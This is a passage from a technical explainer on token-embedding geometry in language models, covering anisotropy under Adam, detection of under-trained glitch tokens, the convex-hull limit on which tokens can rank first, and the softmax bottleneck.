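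$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_i}=\sum_n\big(p_i(n)-y_i(n)\big)\,h(n),\qquad y_i(n)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if token } i \text{ is correct at } n\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At every position, gradient descent moves the correct token's vector towards the hidden state. It moves every other token's vector away from the hidden state by an amount proportional to that token's probability.

A token that never occurs in the text gets only the pushes. Early in training the model gives every token a probability of about 1/V in every context, so over N positions the push on each absent token is roughly

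$$\Delta w_i\approx-\eta\,\frac{N}{V}\,\bar h$$

where η is the learning rate and $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. The push is nearly the same for all absent tokens, and very rare tokens get almost as much of it. Unless the hidden states average to zero, these tokens all drift in the same direction, whatever they mean.

Gao and others described this drift in 2019 and called its result the representation degeneration problem. In their account, as summarised in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024), training pushes rare tokens away from most hidden states until they cluster together, and the token vectors end up in a narrow cone. An experiment in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) supports the central role of rare tokens, since freezing their vectors during training was enough to mitigate the problem for the whole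 vocabulary.

Biś and others showed in 2021 that token vectors spread almost evenly around their own mean, and that most of the cloud's apparent narrowness comes from the mean's distance from the origin. A cone is therefore a poor description of the cloud. An explanation of its shape has to account for why the mean moves, and the gradient alone doesn't.

### Why Adam moves the mean

At any position the probabilities add up to 1, and exactly one token is correct. The gradients therefore cancel over the vocabulary:

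$$\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,h=(1-1)\,h=0$$

The correct token's vector moves towards h by the same amount as the incorrect tokens' vectors move away from it in total, so the mean token vector stays where it started in an untied model trained with plain gradient descent. Momentum doesn't change this because it only reuses earlier steps, and weight decay can only shrink the mean.

Almost nobody trains language models with plain gradient descent. The standard choice is Adam, an optimiser from 2014 that gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average $m_i$ of each token's gradients and a running average $v_i$ of their squares, coordinate by coordinate, and updates

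$$w_i\leftarrow w_i-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after Adam's correction for short averages, $m_i$ is the gradient and $v_i$ is its square. Each coordinate therefore moves by almost exactly η, however small its gradient is.

Take the toy cloud at h = (1, 0.5) and suppose that B is the correct token:

| Token | Probability | Step with gradient descent | First step with Adam |
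|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | −0.62 ηh | (−η, −η) |
| B | 0.23 | +0.77 ηh | (+η, +η) |
| C | 0.02 | −0.02 ηh | (−η, −η) |
| D | 0.13 | −0.13 ηh | (−η, −η) |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0 | (−2η, −2η) |

Token C has a probability of 0.02, but Adam moves it as far as the others. With 50,000 tokens and a single position, 49,999 would move in one direction and one in the other, so the mean would move by nearly a full step. Real batches contain many positions, and later steps average over more past gradients. Both weaken the effect, but nothing makes the steps cancel again.

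Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, worked out how the step sizes depend on frequency. If token i makes up a share $f_i$ of the text, and the size of the hidden state doesn't depend on which token is correct, then the average squared gradient is proportional to

$$f_i\,\mathbb E\big[(1-p_i)^2\mid i\text{ correct}\big]+(1-f_i)\,\mathbb E\big[p_i^2\mid i\text{ not correct}\big]$$

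In their models, the first expectation was unrelated to frequency and the second was nearly proportional to it, so the expression is roughly proportional to $f_i$. They also measured $v_i$ directly, and a linear fit in $f_i$ explained 85 per cent of its variation on average. Since Adam divides by the square root of $v_i$, a token 10,000 times rarer than another takes steps about 100 times as large for the same gradient. Rare tokens mostly receive pushes, so the magnified pushes outweigh the pulls on common tokens, and the mean drifts.

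### Tests of the Adam explanation

If unequal step sizes cause the drift, making them equal should stop it. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk replaced each token's $v_i$ with the average over the vocabulary and called the result Coupled Adam. They used it only for the embeddings and left standard Adam in charge of the other weights. They also trained some models with gradient descent and momentum on the embeddings, after searching for a suitable learning rate. These are the results for GPT-2-style models with 125 million parameters, averaged over three runs on 20 billion tokens:

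| Optimiser for the embeddings | Test loss | Length of mean / average length of vectors | Isotropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 3.03 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Coupled Adam | 2.97 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

This is strong evidence about the cause, because the architecture and the data were the same in all three rows. If the vectors were equally long, a ratio of 0.82 would mean an average cosine of about 0.67. Changing one part of the optimiser removed almost all of this alignment.

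The effect was smaller in larger models. With 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens, the ratio was 0.41 under Adam and 0.14 under Coupled Adam. Some of the shift therefore remained under Coupled Adam, and the remaining shift grew with model and dataset size. All of these models have tied weights. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that the gradients from the input side move the mean, but they didn't test this.

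The shift on the output side doesn't affect predictions, so it can't explain the improvement in loss. The improvement could come from the input side, since the weights are tied, or from Coupled Adam changing how far each token moves relative to the others. It didn't carry over reliably to the large models. With Coupled Adam, their loss was slightly higher on 26 and 52 billion tokens and only 0.001 to 0.002 lower on four times as much text, with a single run in each case.

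Cosines between token vectors also agreed much better with human ratings of word similarity under Coupled Adam. In the 125-million-parameter models, the correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.57. Some of that gain may come just from centring the cloud closer to the origin, which can also be done after training by subtracting the mean vector.

Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, extended the work to models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. They trained 420 models with 16 to 221 million parameters, half of them with tied matrices, at seven learning rates. In the untied models, the mean of the unembedding vectors also moved far from the origin at high learning rates, so tying isn't necessary for the drift.

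They found one way in which the offset does matter. The average logit over the vocabulary equals μ·h, where μ is the mean token vector, so a large offset can make all the logits large. This shift would not change the softmax probabilities in exact arithmetic, but computers round the logits. If one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128, the first token should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding its logit to 128 lowers this to 0.091. Errors like this can make training diverge.

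Their remedy is to subtract the mean from the unembedding matrix after every optimisation step. In an untied model this leaves all probabilities and gradients unchanged, so it can help only by reducing rounding error. They measured stability by how much the loss exceeded, on average, the loss at the best learning rate. Across the five sizes of untied model, this excess was between 0.31 and 0.51 without any remedy and between 0.03 and 0.06 with centring. Capping the size of the logits, an established method, worked about equally well.

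### Token frequency in the cloud

The offset is the same for every token, so it can't tell the model which tokens are common. Differences between token vectors can. Write each hidden state as the average hidden state plus a remainder, h = $\bar h$ + δ. The logit then splits into

$$z_i=w_i\cdot\bar h+w_i\cdot\delta$$

The first part doesn't depend on the context, so it works as a bias for token i. Without any information from the context, a model would predict best with logits equal to the logarithms of the token frequencies. A token 10,000 times as common as another would then need a logit higher by 9.2. We should therefore expect common tokens to lie further along $\bar h$ than rare ones. Unlike the offset, this part of the imprint affects the predictions.

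Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, similarly suggest that the vectors of tokens that are never the correct next token share a direction with a constant component of the model's internal state, which lets the model give all these tokens very negative logits. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public, several measures of how close a token is to being untrained correlated strongly with how often it appears in the data. One measure was the angle between the token's row of W and the average row of untrained tokens. The correlation held across ten orders of magnitude, so it isn't limited to the rarest tokens.

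An older idea is that the top singular directions of word vectors encode frequency. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy* traces this assumption to work by Mu and Viswanath in 2018, and several methods for reducing anisotropy delete those directions because of it. The idea is consistent with the drift, because the largest singular direction of an uncentred matrix points roughly along the mean vector when the mean is far from the origin.

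Vector length also depends on frequency, but less consistently. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's models, the correlation between a token's frequency and the length of its vector was between −0.41 and −0.66 under Adam, so common tokens tended to have shorter vectors. Under Coupled Adam it was between 0.69 and 0.87. The sign depends on the optimiser, probably because length is measured from the origin and rare tokens have drifted furthest along the offset. The correlations also use raw frequencies, which are so skewed that a few very common tokens can dominate the result.

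*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) plots the length of token vectors against the logarithm of token frequency for two versions of OLMo-1B, early in training. In W, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in the text sample, then fell for the most common tokens. A single correlation coefficient would not show this rise and fall. Length is therefore a poor proxy for frequency unless one knows how the model was trained and where the origin lies.

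### Finding under-trained tokens

The shared push can help identify tokens that a model rarely or never saw in training. A vocabulary can contain such tokens because developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. The best-known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a glitch token in the vocabulary that OpenAI made for GPT-2. When such tokens appear in a prompt, the model can produce garbled or invented output. Land and Bartolo developed an automatic way to find them from the model's weights.

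The method relies on what training does to a row with no correct occurrences. The row is roughly its random starting vector plus a push c that all such tokens share. If the starting vectors have length 1 and are nearly orthogonal to each other and to c, two untrained rows have a cosine of about

$$\frac{\|c\|^2}{1+\|c\|^2}$$

This is 0.8 when the push is twice as long as the starting vectors. Averaging many untrained rows cancels most of the random parts and leaves the direction of c.

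Land and Bartolo begin with tokens that are almost certainly untrained, such as placeholders and bytes that never occur in valid text. They average those rows of W to get a reference vector u, and score every token by its cosine distance from u:

$$C_i=1-\frac{w_i\cdot u}{\|w_i\|\,\|u\|}$$

Tokens with low scores are suspected of being under-trained. They use this score for tied models. For untied models they prefer the length of the input embedding, because an input embedding gets a gradient only when its token appears in the text. An unseen token's input embedding therefore stays at its small starting value or decays towards zero, while its row of W gets a gradient at every position.

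The score gives a ranking but no cut-off, so the next step is to test the model's behaviour. Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2 per cent of the vocabulary and prompt the model to repeat each token. The prompts are repetitive enough that an ordinary token gets a high probability. If a suspect's probability stays below 1 per cent in every prompt, they count it as confirmed. They leave out fragments of characters and tokens that the tokenizer can never produce, because they can't build prompts for them automatically. Some of their results are:

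| Model | Weights | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | tied | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| Command R+ | tied | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 |
| Gemma 7B | tied | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Gemma 2B | tied | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | separate | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-J 6B | separate | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 3 8B | separate | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | separate | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

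Confirmed tokens usually made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary. To see how many the cut-off misses, Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on nearly all of OLMo's tokens. They found 191 that failed to reach a probability of 1 per cent, and 175 of these were among the top 2 per cent of suspects.

The counts also support the explanation that these tokens arise when a tokenizer and its model are trained on different text. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same text as its tokenizer and has only 10 confirmed tokens, while OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer but different training data, has more than 170. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer, has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

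A token may fail the test for reasons other than missing data. Gemma 2B has almost four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B, although both have vocabularies of 256,000 tokens. A smaller model may be worse at repeating odd strings. A token can also be impossible to rank first because its vector lies inside the convex hull. Even so, a score calculated from the weights alone predicted how the models behaved, and few other interpretations of the cloud have produced such predictions.

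### The effect of weight tying

In a tied model, the same matrix gets gradients from both the input and output ends of the network. To find out which end determines its shape, Lopardo and colleagues compared tied matrices with the separate input and output matrices of similar untied models. The most similar pair of models was two releases of OLMo-1B, which share an architecture but were trained on different versions of a dataset. The other pairs were GPT-Neo-2.7B with Pythia-2.8B, and Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-8B.

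Separately trained models have different axes, so Lopardo and colleagues first fitted a rotation or a general linear map from one matrix to the other. They then averaged the cosine between each token's two vectors. They also measured how many of a token's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both matrices, which needs no map:

| Similarity to the tied matrix | Untied output matrix | Untied input matrix |
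|---|---|---|
| OLMo, cosine after rotation | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| OLMo, cosine after linear map | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia, cosine after rotation | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia, cosine after linear map | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| OLMo, shared neighbours | 73% | 50% |
| Qwen3, shared neighbours | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia, shared neighbours | 41% | 37% |

In every row of the table, the tied matrix resembles the output matrix more than the input matrix. A common offset could account for part of the cosine results, because a rotation can line up the means of two clouds. Shared neighbours are less sensitive to such an offset. The evidence from GPT-Neo and Pythia is the weakest, because the difference in shared neighbours is small. Overall, the comparison supports treating a tied matrix mainly as an unembedding matrix, as studies of GPT-2's cloud do.

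Lopardo and colleagues attribute the bias to stronger gradients from the output side. When they trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, the output side supplied about 70 per cent of the total gradient norm during the first 1,000 steps. The output matrix also changes more than the input matrix in untied models. After 20,000 steps, the untied OLMo-1B's output vectors had an average cosine of 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for its input vectors.

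A token's row of W gets a gradient at every position, while its input embedding gets one only when the token occurs. The output matrix might therefore move farther than the input matrix only for rare tokens. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, checked this in Pythia-160m by sorting tokens into ten groups by frequency. The output matrix moved about 3.2 times as far as the input matrix in every group, so rare tokens don't fully explain the difference.

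The causal test gave a much smaller effect. Lopardo and colleagues trained another tied OLMo-1B with the input-side gradients multiplied by five. With this change, the matrix's similarity to an untied input matrix after 10,000 steps rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to an untied output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they come from one run per setting. If the input side would otherwise have contributed 30 per cent of the gradient norm, the multiplication raised its share to about 68 per cent, yet the matrix still resembled the output matrix far more. Gradient size therefore seems to be only part of the cause.

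Tying might also make the first layers' work harder, since they receive vectors that mainly suit the output. To measure this, Lopardo and colleagues trained a linear translator for each layer to predict the model's final output from that layer's state. At the input to the first layer, the remaining error was 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The gap narrowed in later layers, and Lopardo and colleagues caution that these layers may compensate for the early difference.

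In Guha's measurements of input embeddings, nearly all the models with high average cosines had tied weights. Tying helps explain this because the push from the output layer, which makes the mean drift, reaches the input embeddings only in tied models. It can't be the full explanation, because Gemma 3 27B has tied weights and its vectors are close to orthogonal. Training settings also differ between models, and Kulkarni and colleagues found that batch size and weight decay strongly affect the effective rank of W.

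### Outlier dimensions and the architecture

Two other explanations of anisotropy compete with the one based on frequency and Adam. Timkey and van Schijndel argued in 2021 that a few "rogue" dimensions with unusually large values dominate the measurements. Godey and others argued in 2024 that anisotropy is inherent in the transformer architecture and arises from how attention learns.

For the token vectors, the first is less of a rival than it seems. With m again as the mean of the length-1 token vectors, the average cosine splits into a sum over coordinates:

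$$\text{average cosine}\approx\|m\|^2=\sum_{k=1}^d m_k^2$$

In GPT-2 small, m's estimated length of 0.52 could come entirely from one coordinate, or each of the 768 coordinates could have a value of about 0.019. Rotating the cloud turns one case into the other without changing any cosine. Outlier dimensions therefore describe how the offset lies relative to the axes, but they don't explain why it exists.

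Adam could play a part in both, because it adjusts each coordinate separately and so treats the axes as special. In the table for the toy cloud, for example, the hidden state is (1, 0.5), but Adam's first step goes along the diagonal. That step spreads the offset evenly over the coordinates instead of concentrating it in a few outliers. Over many steps, however, a coordinate of h that always has the same sign would build up a larger offset than one that keeps changing sign. Measuring $m_k^2$ for each coordinate in models trained with Adam and with Coupled Adam would show whether the optimiser produces the outliers too.

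The architectural explanation mostly concerns hidden states, while the Adam explanation concerns token vectors. In the experiments with Coupled Adam, the mean of the token vectors stayed near the origin in small models with an ordinary transformer architecture, which is strong evidence that the architecture alone does not shift it. The architecture may still contribute, because the shared push on rare tokens requires an average hidden state well away from zero, and attention could be one reason the average is not near zero.

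Training affects hidden states too. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy* describes a small text encoder whose training target gave part of the credit for each correct word to words with similar grammatical roles. With the same architecture, rare words received more useful gradients, and the average cosine between hidden states fell. The experiment used only 10 million words of text. It also didn't measure the unembedding matrix, so it can't show whether the token vectors and the hidden states became more even for the same reason.

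## The convex hull of the cloud and the tokens that can never rank first

The positions of the token vectors limit what the model can output. One limit comes from the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the points. If a token's vector lies strictly inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors and the model has no biases, no hidden state gives that token the highest logit. A model that always writes its most probable token will therefore never write that one.

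### The hull theorem

Suppose that the vector of token t is a weighted average of the other token vectors. Taking the dot product with h shows that its logit is the same weighted average of their logits:

$$w_t=\sum_{i\ne t}a_iw_i\quad\Rightarrow\quad z_t=\sum_{i\ne t}a_iz_i,\qquad a_i\ge0,\quad\sum_{i\ne t}a_i=1$$

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so some other token's logit is at least as high as t's. If t's vector is strictly inside the hull, we can choose weights that are all positive, so t can tie for first place only if all V logits are equal. If the cloud isn't flat, this happens only at h = 0.

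In the toy cloud, D = 0.325 A + 0.325 B + 0.35 C. At h = (1, 0.5), the logits of A, B and C are 2, 1 and −1.5, and their weighted average is 0.45, which is D's logit.

Conversely, if a token vector is not a weighted average of the others, it is a corner of the hull, and a flat boundary separates it from all of them. A hidden state perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the token's side, gives the token the highest logit. Without biases, the length of h doesn't affect the ranking, so the token can still rank first when normalisation fixes that length. But LayerNorm also removes one direction and adds an offset, which could still prevent a few corner tokens from ranking first.

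Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved the theorem for language models and named the effect stolen probability because interior words lose probability to words on the hull. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call tokens that can never rank first unargmaxable and treat the theorem as part of a wider restriction on rankings. Four tokens have 24 possible orders, but a two-dimensional softmax without biases can produce only 12 of them. In the toy cloud, the missing orders include all six with D first. With ten tokens in two dimensions, only 90 of about 3.6 million orders are possible.

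### A ceiling on the token's probability

An interior token can still have a probability above zero, so a model that samples at random from its predictions may write it occasionally. How often depends on the weights. Because the exponential function is convex, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials:

$$e^{z_t}\le\sum_{i\ne t}a_i\,e^{z_i}\le a_{\max}\sum_{i\ne t}e^{z_i}\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_t\le\frac{a_{\max}}{1+a_{\max}}$$

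Here $a_{\max}$ is the largest weight. For D the ceiling is 0.35/1.35, or about 0.26. Since $a_{\max}$ is below 1, no interior token can have half the probability.

A sharper version uses the entropy of the weights, $H(a)=-\sum_i a_i\log a_i$:

$$p_t\le\frac{1}{1+e^{H(a)}}$$

This gives D's exact maximum, 0.2501, which D reaches near h = (−0.019, −0.019), where the dual point is D itself. In the toy network, the final normalisation keeps h away from the origin, so D never gets above about 0.20. In a real cloud, many sets of weights can give the same vector, and the set with the largest entropy gives the lowest ceiling.

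The ceiling is very low for a token in the middle of a large cloud. If its vector is the average of all the others, every weight is 1/(V − 1) and the ceiling is 1/V, the probability the token would have under a uniform distribution. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that is about 0.00002.

### Why interior tokens are rare in high dimensions

A token is a corner of the hull if it has the largest logit when h points along its own vector. If the token vectors scatter evenly around the origin with lengths close to 1, the token's own logit is then about 1, while the other logits are roughly cosines between random directions, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The largest of V such cosines is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln V/d}$, so the token ranks first once d is larger than about 2 ln V. This threshold is only about 18 dimensions for 10,000 tokens and 22 for 50,257. The estimate fits a simulation by Grivas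 and colleagues, who expect no unargmaxable tokens among 10,000 random vectors beyond about 30 dimensions.

Tokens with short vectors are more likely to be unable to rank first. Among 50,257 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine between a given vector and any other is about 0.15, so another token scores higher along a token's own direction only if that token's distance from the centre is below about 15 per cent of the typical distance. In 4,096 dimensions, the limit is about 6.6 per cent. Even a token below the limit may rank first in some other direction.

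Demeter and colleagues expected larger vocabularies to offset at least part of the benefit of more dimensions. In an evenly scattered cloud the offset is small, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Going from 50,257 tokens to Gemma-3-4B's 262,000 raises the limit from 6.6 to about 7.2 per cent. Trained clouds aren't evenly scattered, so one has to test the actual matrix.

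### Searches in trained models

Demeter and colleagues searched small recurrent language models, with 50 to 200 dimensions, for words whose vectors lie inside the convex hull. Computing the exact hull was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate method. In a ten-dimensional test, it found 68 per cent of the interior points with almost no false positives. In their AWD-LSTM models, it classified 6,155 words as interior at 50 dimensions and 2,064 at 200. These counts are unreliable because the researchers tuned the method for each model to classify at least 1,000 words as interior.

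The probabilities are better evidence. For each word, they took its highest probability on the training text, then averaged these values over the 500 highest-scoring words in each group. At 50 dimensions, the average was 0.004 per cent for interior words and 44 per cent for the rest. A simple model based on counts of three-word sequences reached 21 per cent on the interior words, so the text contained contexts that made them likely. At 200 dimensions, the interior words still averaged 0.11 per cent.

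Demeter and colleagues took a more powerful architecture, which averages several softmaxes, and mixed in the three-word counts wherever an interior word was likely. This lowered test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 646 to 307 on interior words but only from 67.4 to 67.0 overall.

Grivas and colleagues replaced the approximate method with an exact one. Token t ranks first if its logit is higher than every other token's, and each of these conditions is a linear inequality in h. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can therefore decide whether any h meets all of them:

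$$\text{maximise } r\quad\text{subject to}\quad(w_i-w_t)\cdot h+r\,\|w_i-w_t\|\le b_t-b_i\ \text{ for all } i\ne t$$

They also limit every coordinate of h to between −100 and 100. If a solution with positive r exists, r is the radius of a ball of hidden states for which t wins, so it also indicates how precisely the network has to aim. Without one, t can't rank first within those limits. For D in the toy cloud, the conditions are

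$$1.7h_1-0.3h_2<0,\qquad-0.3h_1+1.7h_2<0,\qquad-1.3h_1-1.3h_2<0$$

Multiplying the three inequalities by 0.325, 0.325 and 0.35 and adding them gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. The weights that place D inside the hull therefore prove that the program has no solution.

Running the linear program for every token in the vocabulary would take too long, so Grivas and colleagues try a faster search first. It starts with h equal to the token's own vector. If another token wins, the search reflects h across the boundary where the two tokens tie, and repeats this up to 2,500 times. They run the linear program only for tokens where the search finds no winning h within the limits. The whole experiment took three days on a desktop processor.

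They tested 150 models and found unargmaxable tokens in 13, all of them translation models from one collection with 512 dimensions. Of the 427 different tokens affected, only two were recognisable word stems, "erecti" and a Russian stem meaning "preliminary". Most of the rest were single characters or junk strings. None of the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had any, and the search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average.

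### The effect of biases

With biases, the logit is still a dot product if we append $b_i$ to each token vector and the number 1 to h. A token that is inside the hull of W can then rank first if its bias is high enough. In the toy cloud, D can win as soon as

$$b_D>0.325\,b_A+0.325\,b_B+0.35\,b_C$$

If the other biases are zero, any positive bias lets D rank first for some hidden states, but with a bias of 0.1 these all lie within about 0.12 of the origin. The toy network's normalisation never produces such short vectors, so D would need a bias of about 0.6 to rank first in practice. Demeter and colleagues argue that biases change the stolen probability only by a constant factor. This is correct for the upper limit on a token's probability, but a bias can also let a token rank first when it otherwise never could.

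A very negative bias can also keep a corner token from ranking first. The token wins if h is long enough in the right direction, but the network may be unable to produce an h that long. This probably explains an odd result from Grivas and colleagues. In the Arabic–English model, the quick search failed for 40 tokens, yet the final count of unargmaxable tokens was 184. The other 144 presumably won only when a coordinate of h was outside the limit of ±100. Grivas and colleagues checked this limit in two other models, on 10 million sentence pairs each, and no coordinate exceeded it. The 144 tokens therefore probably can't rank first in practice, although the hull theorem doesn't rule them out.

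### The discovery of glitch tokens

The convex hull got wider attention in early 2023 as a possible explanation for glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) clustered GPT token embeddings and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. They kept finding the same strange strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", instead of typical members of the clusters. Many of these strings were among the tokens nearest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary.

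They then asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens and passed the failures on to ChatGPT. This left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were fragments that the model completed, such as "bsite", which it repeated as "website". The other 133 caused stranger behaviour. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", and when GPT-3 was asked to repeat other tokens, it responded with evasions or insults.

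In the discussion of the original post, *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, readers traced where several of the strings came from. Some were the usernames of people who had posted tens of thousands of comments in a Reddit forum devoted to counting upwards, which fits the explanation that the tokenizer and the model were trained on different text. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* supports this by counting how often GPT-2's tokens occur in OpenWebText, a public collection similar to GPT-2's training data. The rarest tokens overlapped heavily with the known glitch tokens.

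The position near the centroid was not universal. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins compared three models:

| Model | Average distance from centroid | Distance of typical glitch tokens | Exact repetitions of 85 glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.39 | 1.53 (nearest) | 18 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.84 | 3.33 (farthest) | 43 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.06 (nearest) | 17 |

In the repetition test, each model's prompt contained three examples of a string followed by its copy. All three models copied at least 82 per cent of ordinary words but did much worse on glitch tokens. The hull theorem can't explain this for every such token in GPT-2 XL, because the glitch token "rawdownload" is the point farthest from the centroid, and the farthest point is always a corner of the hull.

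### Three million random directions

In GPT-J, the glitch tokens are close enough to the centroid that they could plausibly lie inside the convex hull. Another researcher conjectured that models can't produce these tokens because their vectors lie inside the hull, and tested this without computing the hull. A token inside the hull can never have the largest dot product with any direction, so the researcher drew 3 million random directions in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional space and recorded which token had the largest dot product with each.

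Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never ranked first, including 85 of the 133 glitch tokens. In a control that replaced the trained vectors with random ones, every token ranked first at least 16 times. Chance in the sampling therefore doesn't explain the result, which shows that the glitch tokens occupy an unusual place in the cloud.

Failing to rank first in any of 3 million random directions doesn't show that a token is inside the hull. If a token ranks first in one direction out of 10 million, 3 million draws will usually miss it. Short vectors normally rank first in such small shares of directions. In an evenly scattered cloud of this size, a token with half the typical length easily ranks first along its own vector, so it is a corner of the hull. But to rank first in a random direction, it would need a logit seven or eight standard deviations above its average, and the chance of that is well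 below one in a trillion. Distances from the centroid don't settle the question either. GPT-J's most central glitch tokens are at about 6.2 per cent of the typical distance, just below the 6.6 per cent limit for ranking first along their own direction, but a token that doesn't rank first there may still do so in another direction.

The test also seems to have used the wrong matrix. It used GPT-J's token embeddings to compute the outputs, which is correct only if the input and output weights are tied. According to a commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, GPT-J's input and output matrices are separate. The tokens that ranked first most often included "gif" and "kids", which are also among the farthest from the centroid in Rumbelow and Watkins's data, so both analyses probably used the input embeddings. If so, the 510 tokens are not direct evidence of what GPT-J can output.

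The list of tokens that never ranked first gives another reason for doubt. The first 93 tokens in the vocabulary are the letters, digits and punctuation marks on an American keyboard, and 72 of them were on the list. Only 62 of the 93 are letters or digits, so the list included at least 10 ordinary punctuation marks, which a working language model has to produce.

### Unspeakable and hard-to-speak tokens in GPT-2

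GPT-2 avoids the problem of separate matrices because its weights are tied, meaning it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A follow-up on GPT-2 distinguished unspeakable tokens from hard-to-speak ones. An unspeakable token doesn't rank first for any direction of the final hidden state. A hard-to-speak token doesn't rank first when the hidden state points along the token's own vector, so the network has to produce a hidden state in a different direction to output it. A network that never saw the token in training hasn't been trained to do this.

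For example, suppose we add a token E at (0.5, −0.6) to the toy cloud. When h equals E's vector, A scores 1 and E only 0.61, so E is hard to speak. It is not unspeakable, though, because at h = (1, −3) it scores 2.3 while A and C score 2. Moving the centre or changing the inner product can change which tokens are hard to speak, but not which tokens lie inside the hull.

The follow-up found 14 printable hard-to-speak tokens in GPT-2 small and 33 in GPT-2 XL. For 29 of those 33, "rawdownload" ranked first instead. Untrained tokens lie close together, so the one farthest out tends to rank first along any of their vectors.

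A linear program then classified 11 of the 14 tokens in GPT-2 small as unspeakable, but only 4 of the 33 in GPT-2 XL. After adding the bias, the researcher concluded that all 33 were unspeakable. According to a later notice on the post, the code has an important bug and there are probably fewer unspeakable tokens than the text suggests.

The notice doesn't describe the bug, but the published program contains an error that could be it. The program requires the token's logit to exceed the logit of every token in the vocabulary, including itself, by a small margin. No logit can exceed itself, so with exact arithmetic the program would find every token unspeakable. For " externalTo", it found a solution with a margin of 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ but not with 1.01 × 10⁻⁷, which matches the usual rounding tolerance of such solvers. The program also maximised the token's logit instead of its lead over the others,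 so its solutions tended to be near-ties in which rounding could decide which token ranked first.

The results with the bias are also doubtful because GPT-2's only output bias comes from the LayerNorm offset multiplied by W, so its logits are still dot products between W and a single vector. Such a bias can't move a corner token inside the hull, although it can limit which directions the network reaches. The published version without the bias restricts each coordinate to between −1 and 1. These limits are harmless without a bias, but if the later run kept them, it excluded hidden states that GPT-2 can produce.

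The results of Grivas and colleagues are more reliable for GPT-2, because their search found a hidden state that ranks each token first, and anyone can check such a state by computing the logits. LayerNorm might still prevent the model from producing some of those states, but then the hull theorem wouldn't be the reason GPT-2 fails to output its glitch tokens. A simpler explanation is that training gave these tokens very low logits for the hidden states that occur in real text, and the network never learned to produce the unusual states that would rank them first.

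## How the matrix confines a model's outputs to a subspace and an ellipsoid

The convex hull limits which tokens can rank first. W also limits the probabilities, because the model computes tens of thousands of them from only d numbers. Its possible outputs form an at most d-dimensional subset of all distributions over the vocabulary, and the final normalisation further restricts them to the surface of an ellipsoid. The subset and the ellipsoid both depend on W, so outsiders can learn about the matrix from the model's outputs.

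### The softmax bottleneck

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, gave the first limit its name. Take a number of different contexts and stack their hidden states as the rows of a matrix H. The logits for all the contexts are then

$$Z=HW^\top,\qquad \operatorname{rank}(Z)\le d$$

The rank of Z is at most d because every row is a weighted sum of the same d vectors, the columns of W. A perfect model would need Z to match the table of true log-probabilities, apart from a constant added to each row, which the softmax cancels. Such constants change the rank of a table by at most one. If the true table has a rank above d + 1, the model must give the wrong probabilities for at least one context, however good its other layers are.

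In the toy cloud, D = 0.325 A + 0.325 B + 0.35 C. The weights sum to one, so for every hidden state

$$\log p_D=0.325\log p_A+0.325\log p_B+0.35\log p_C$$

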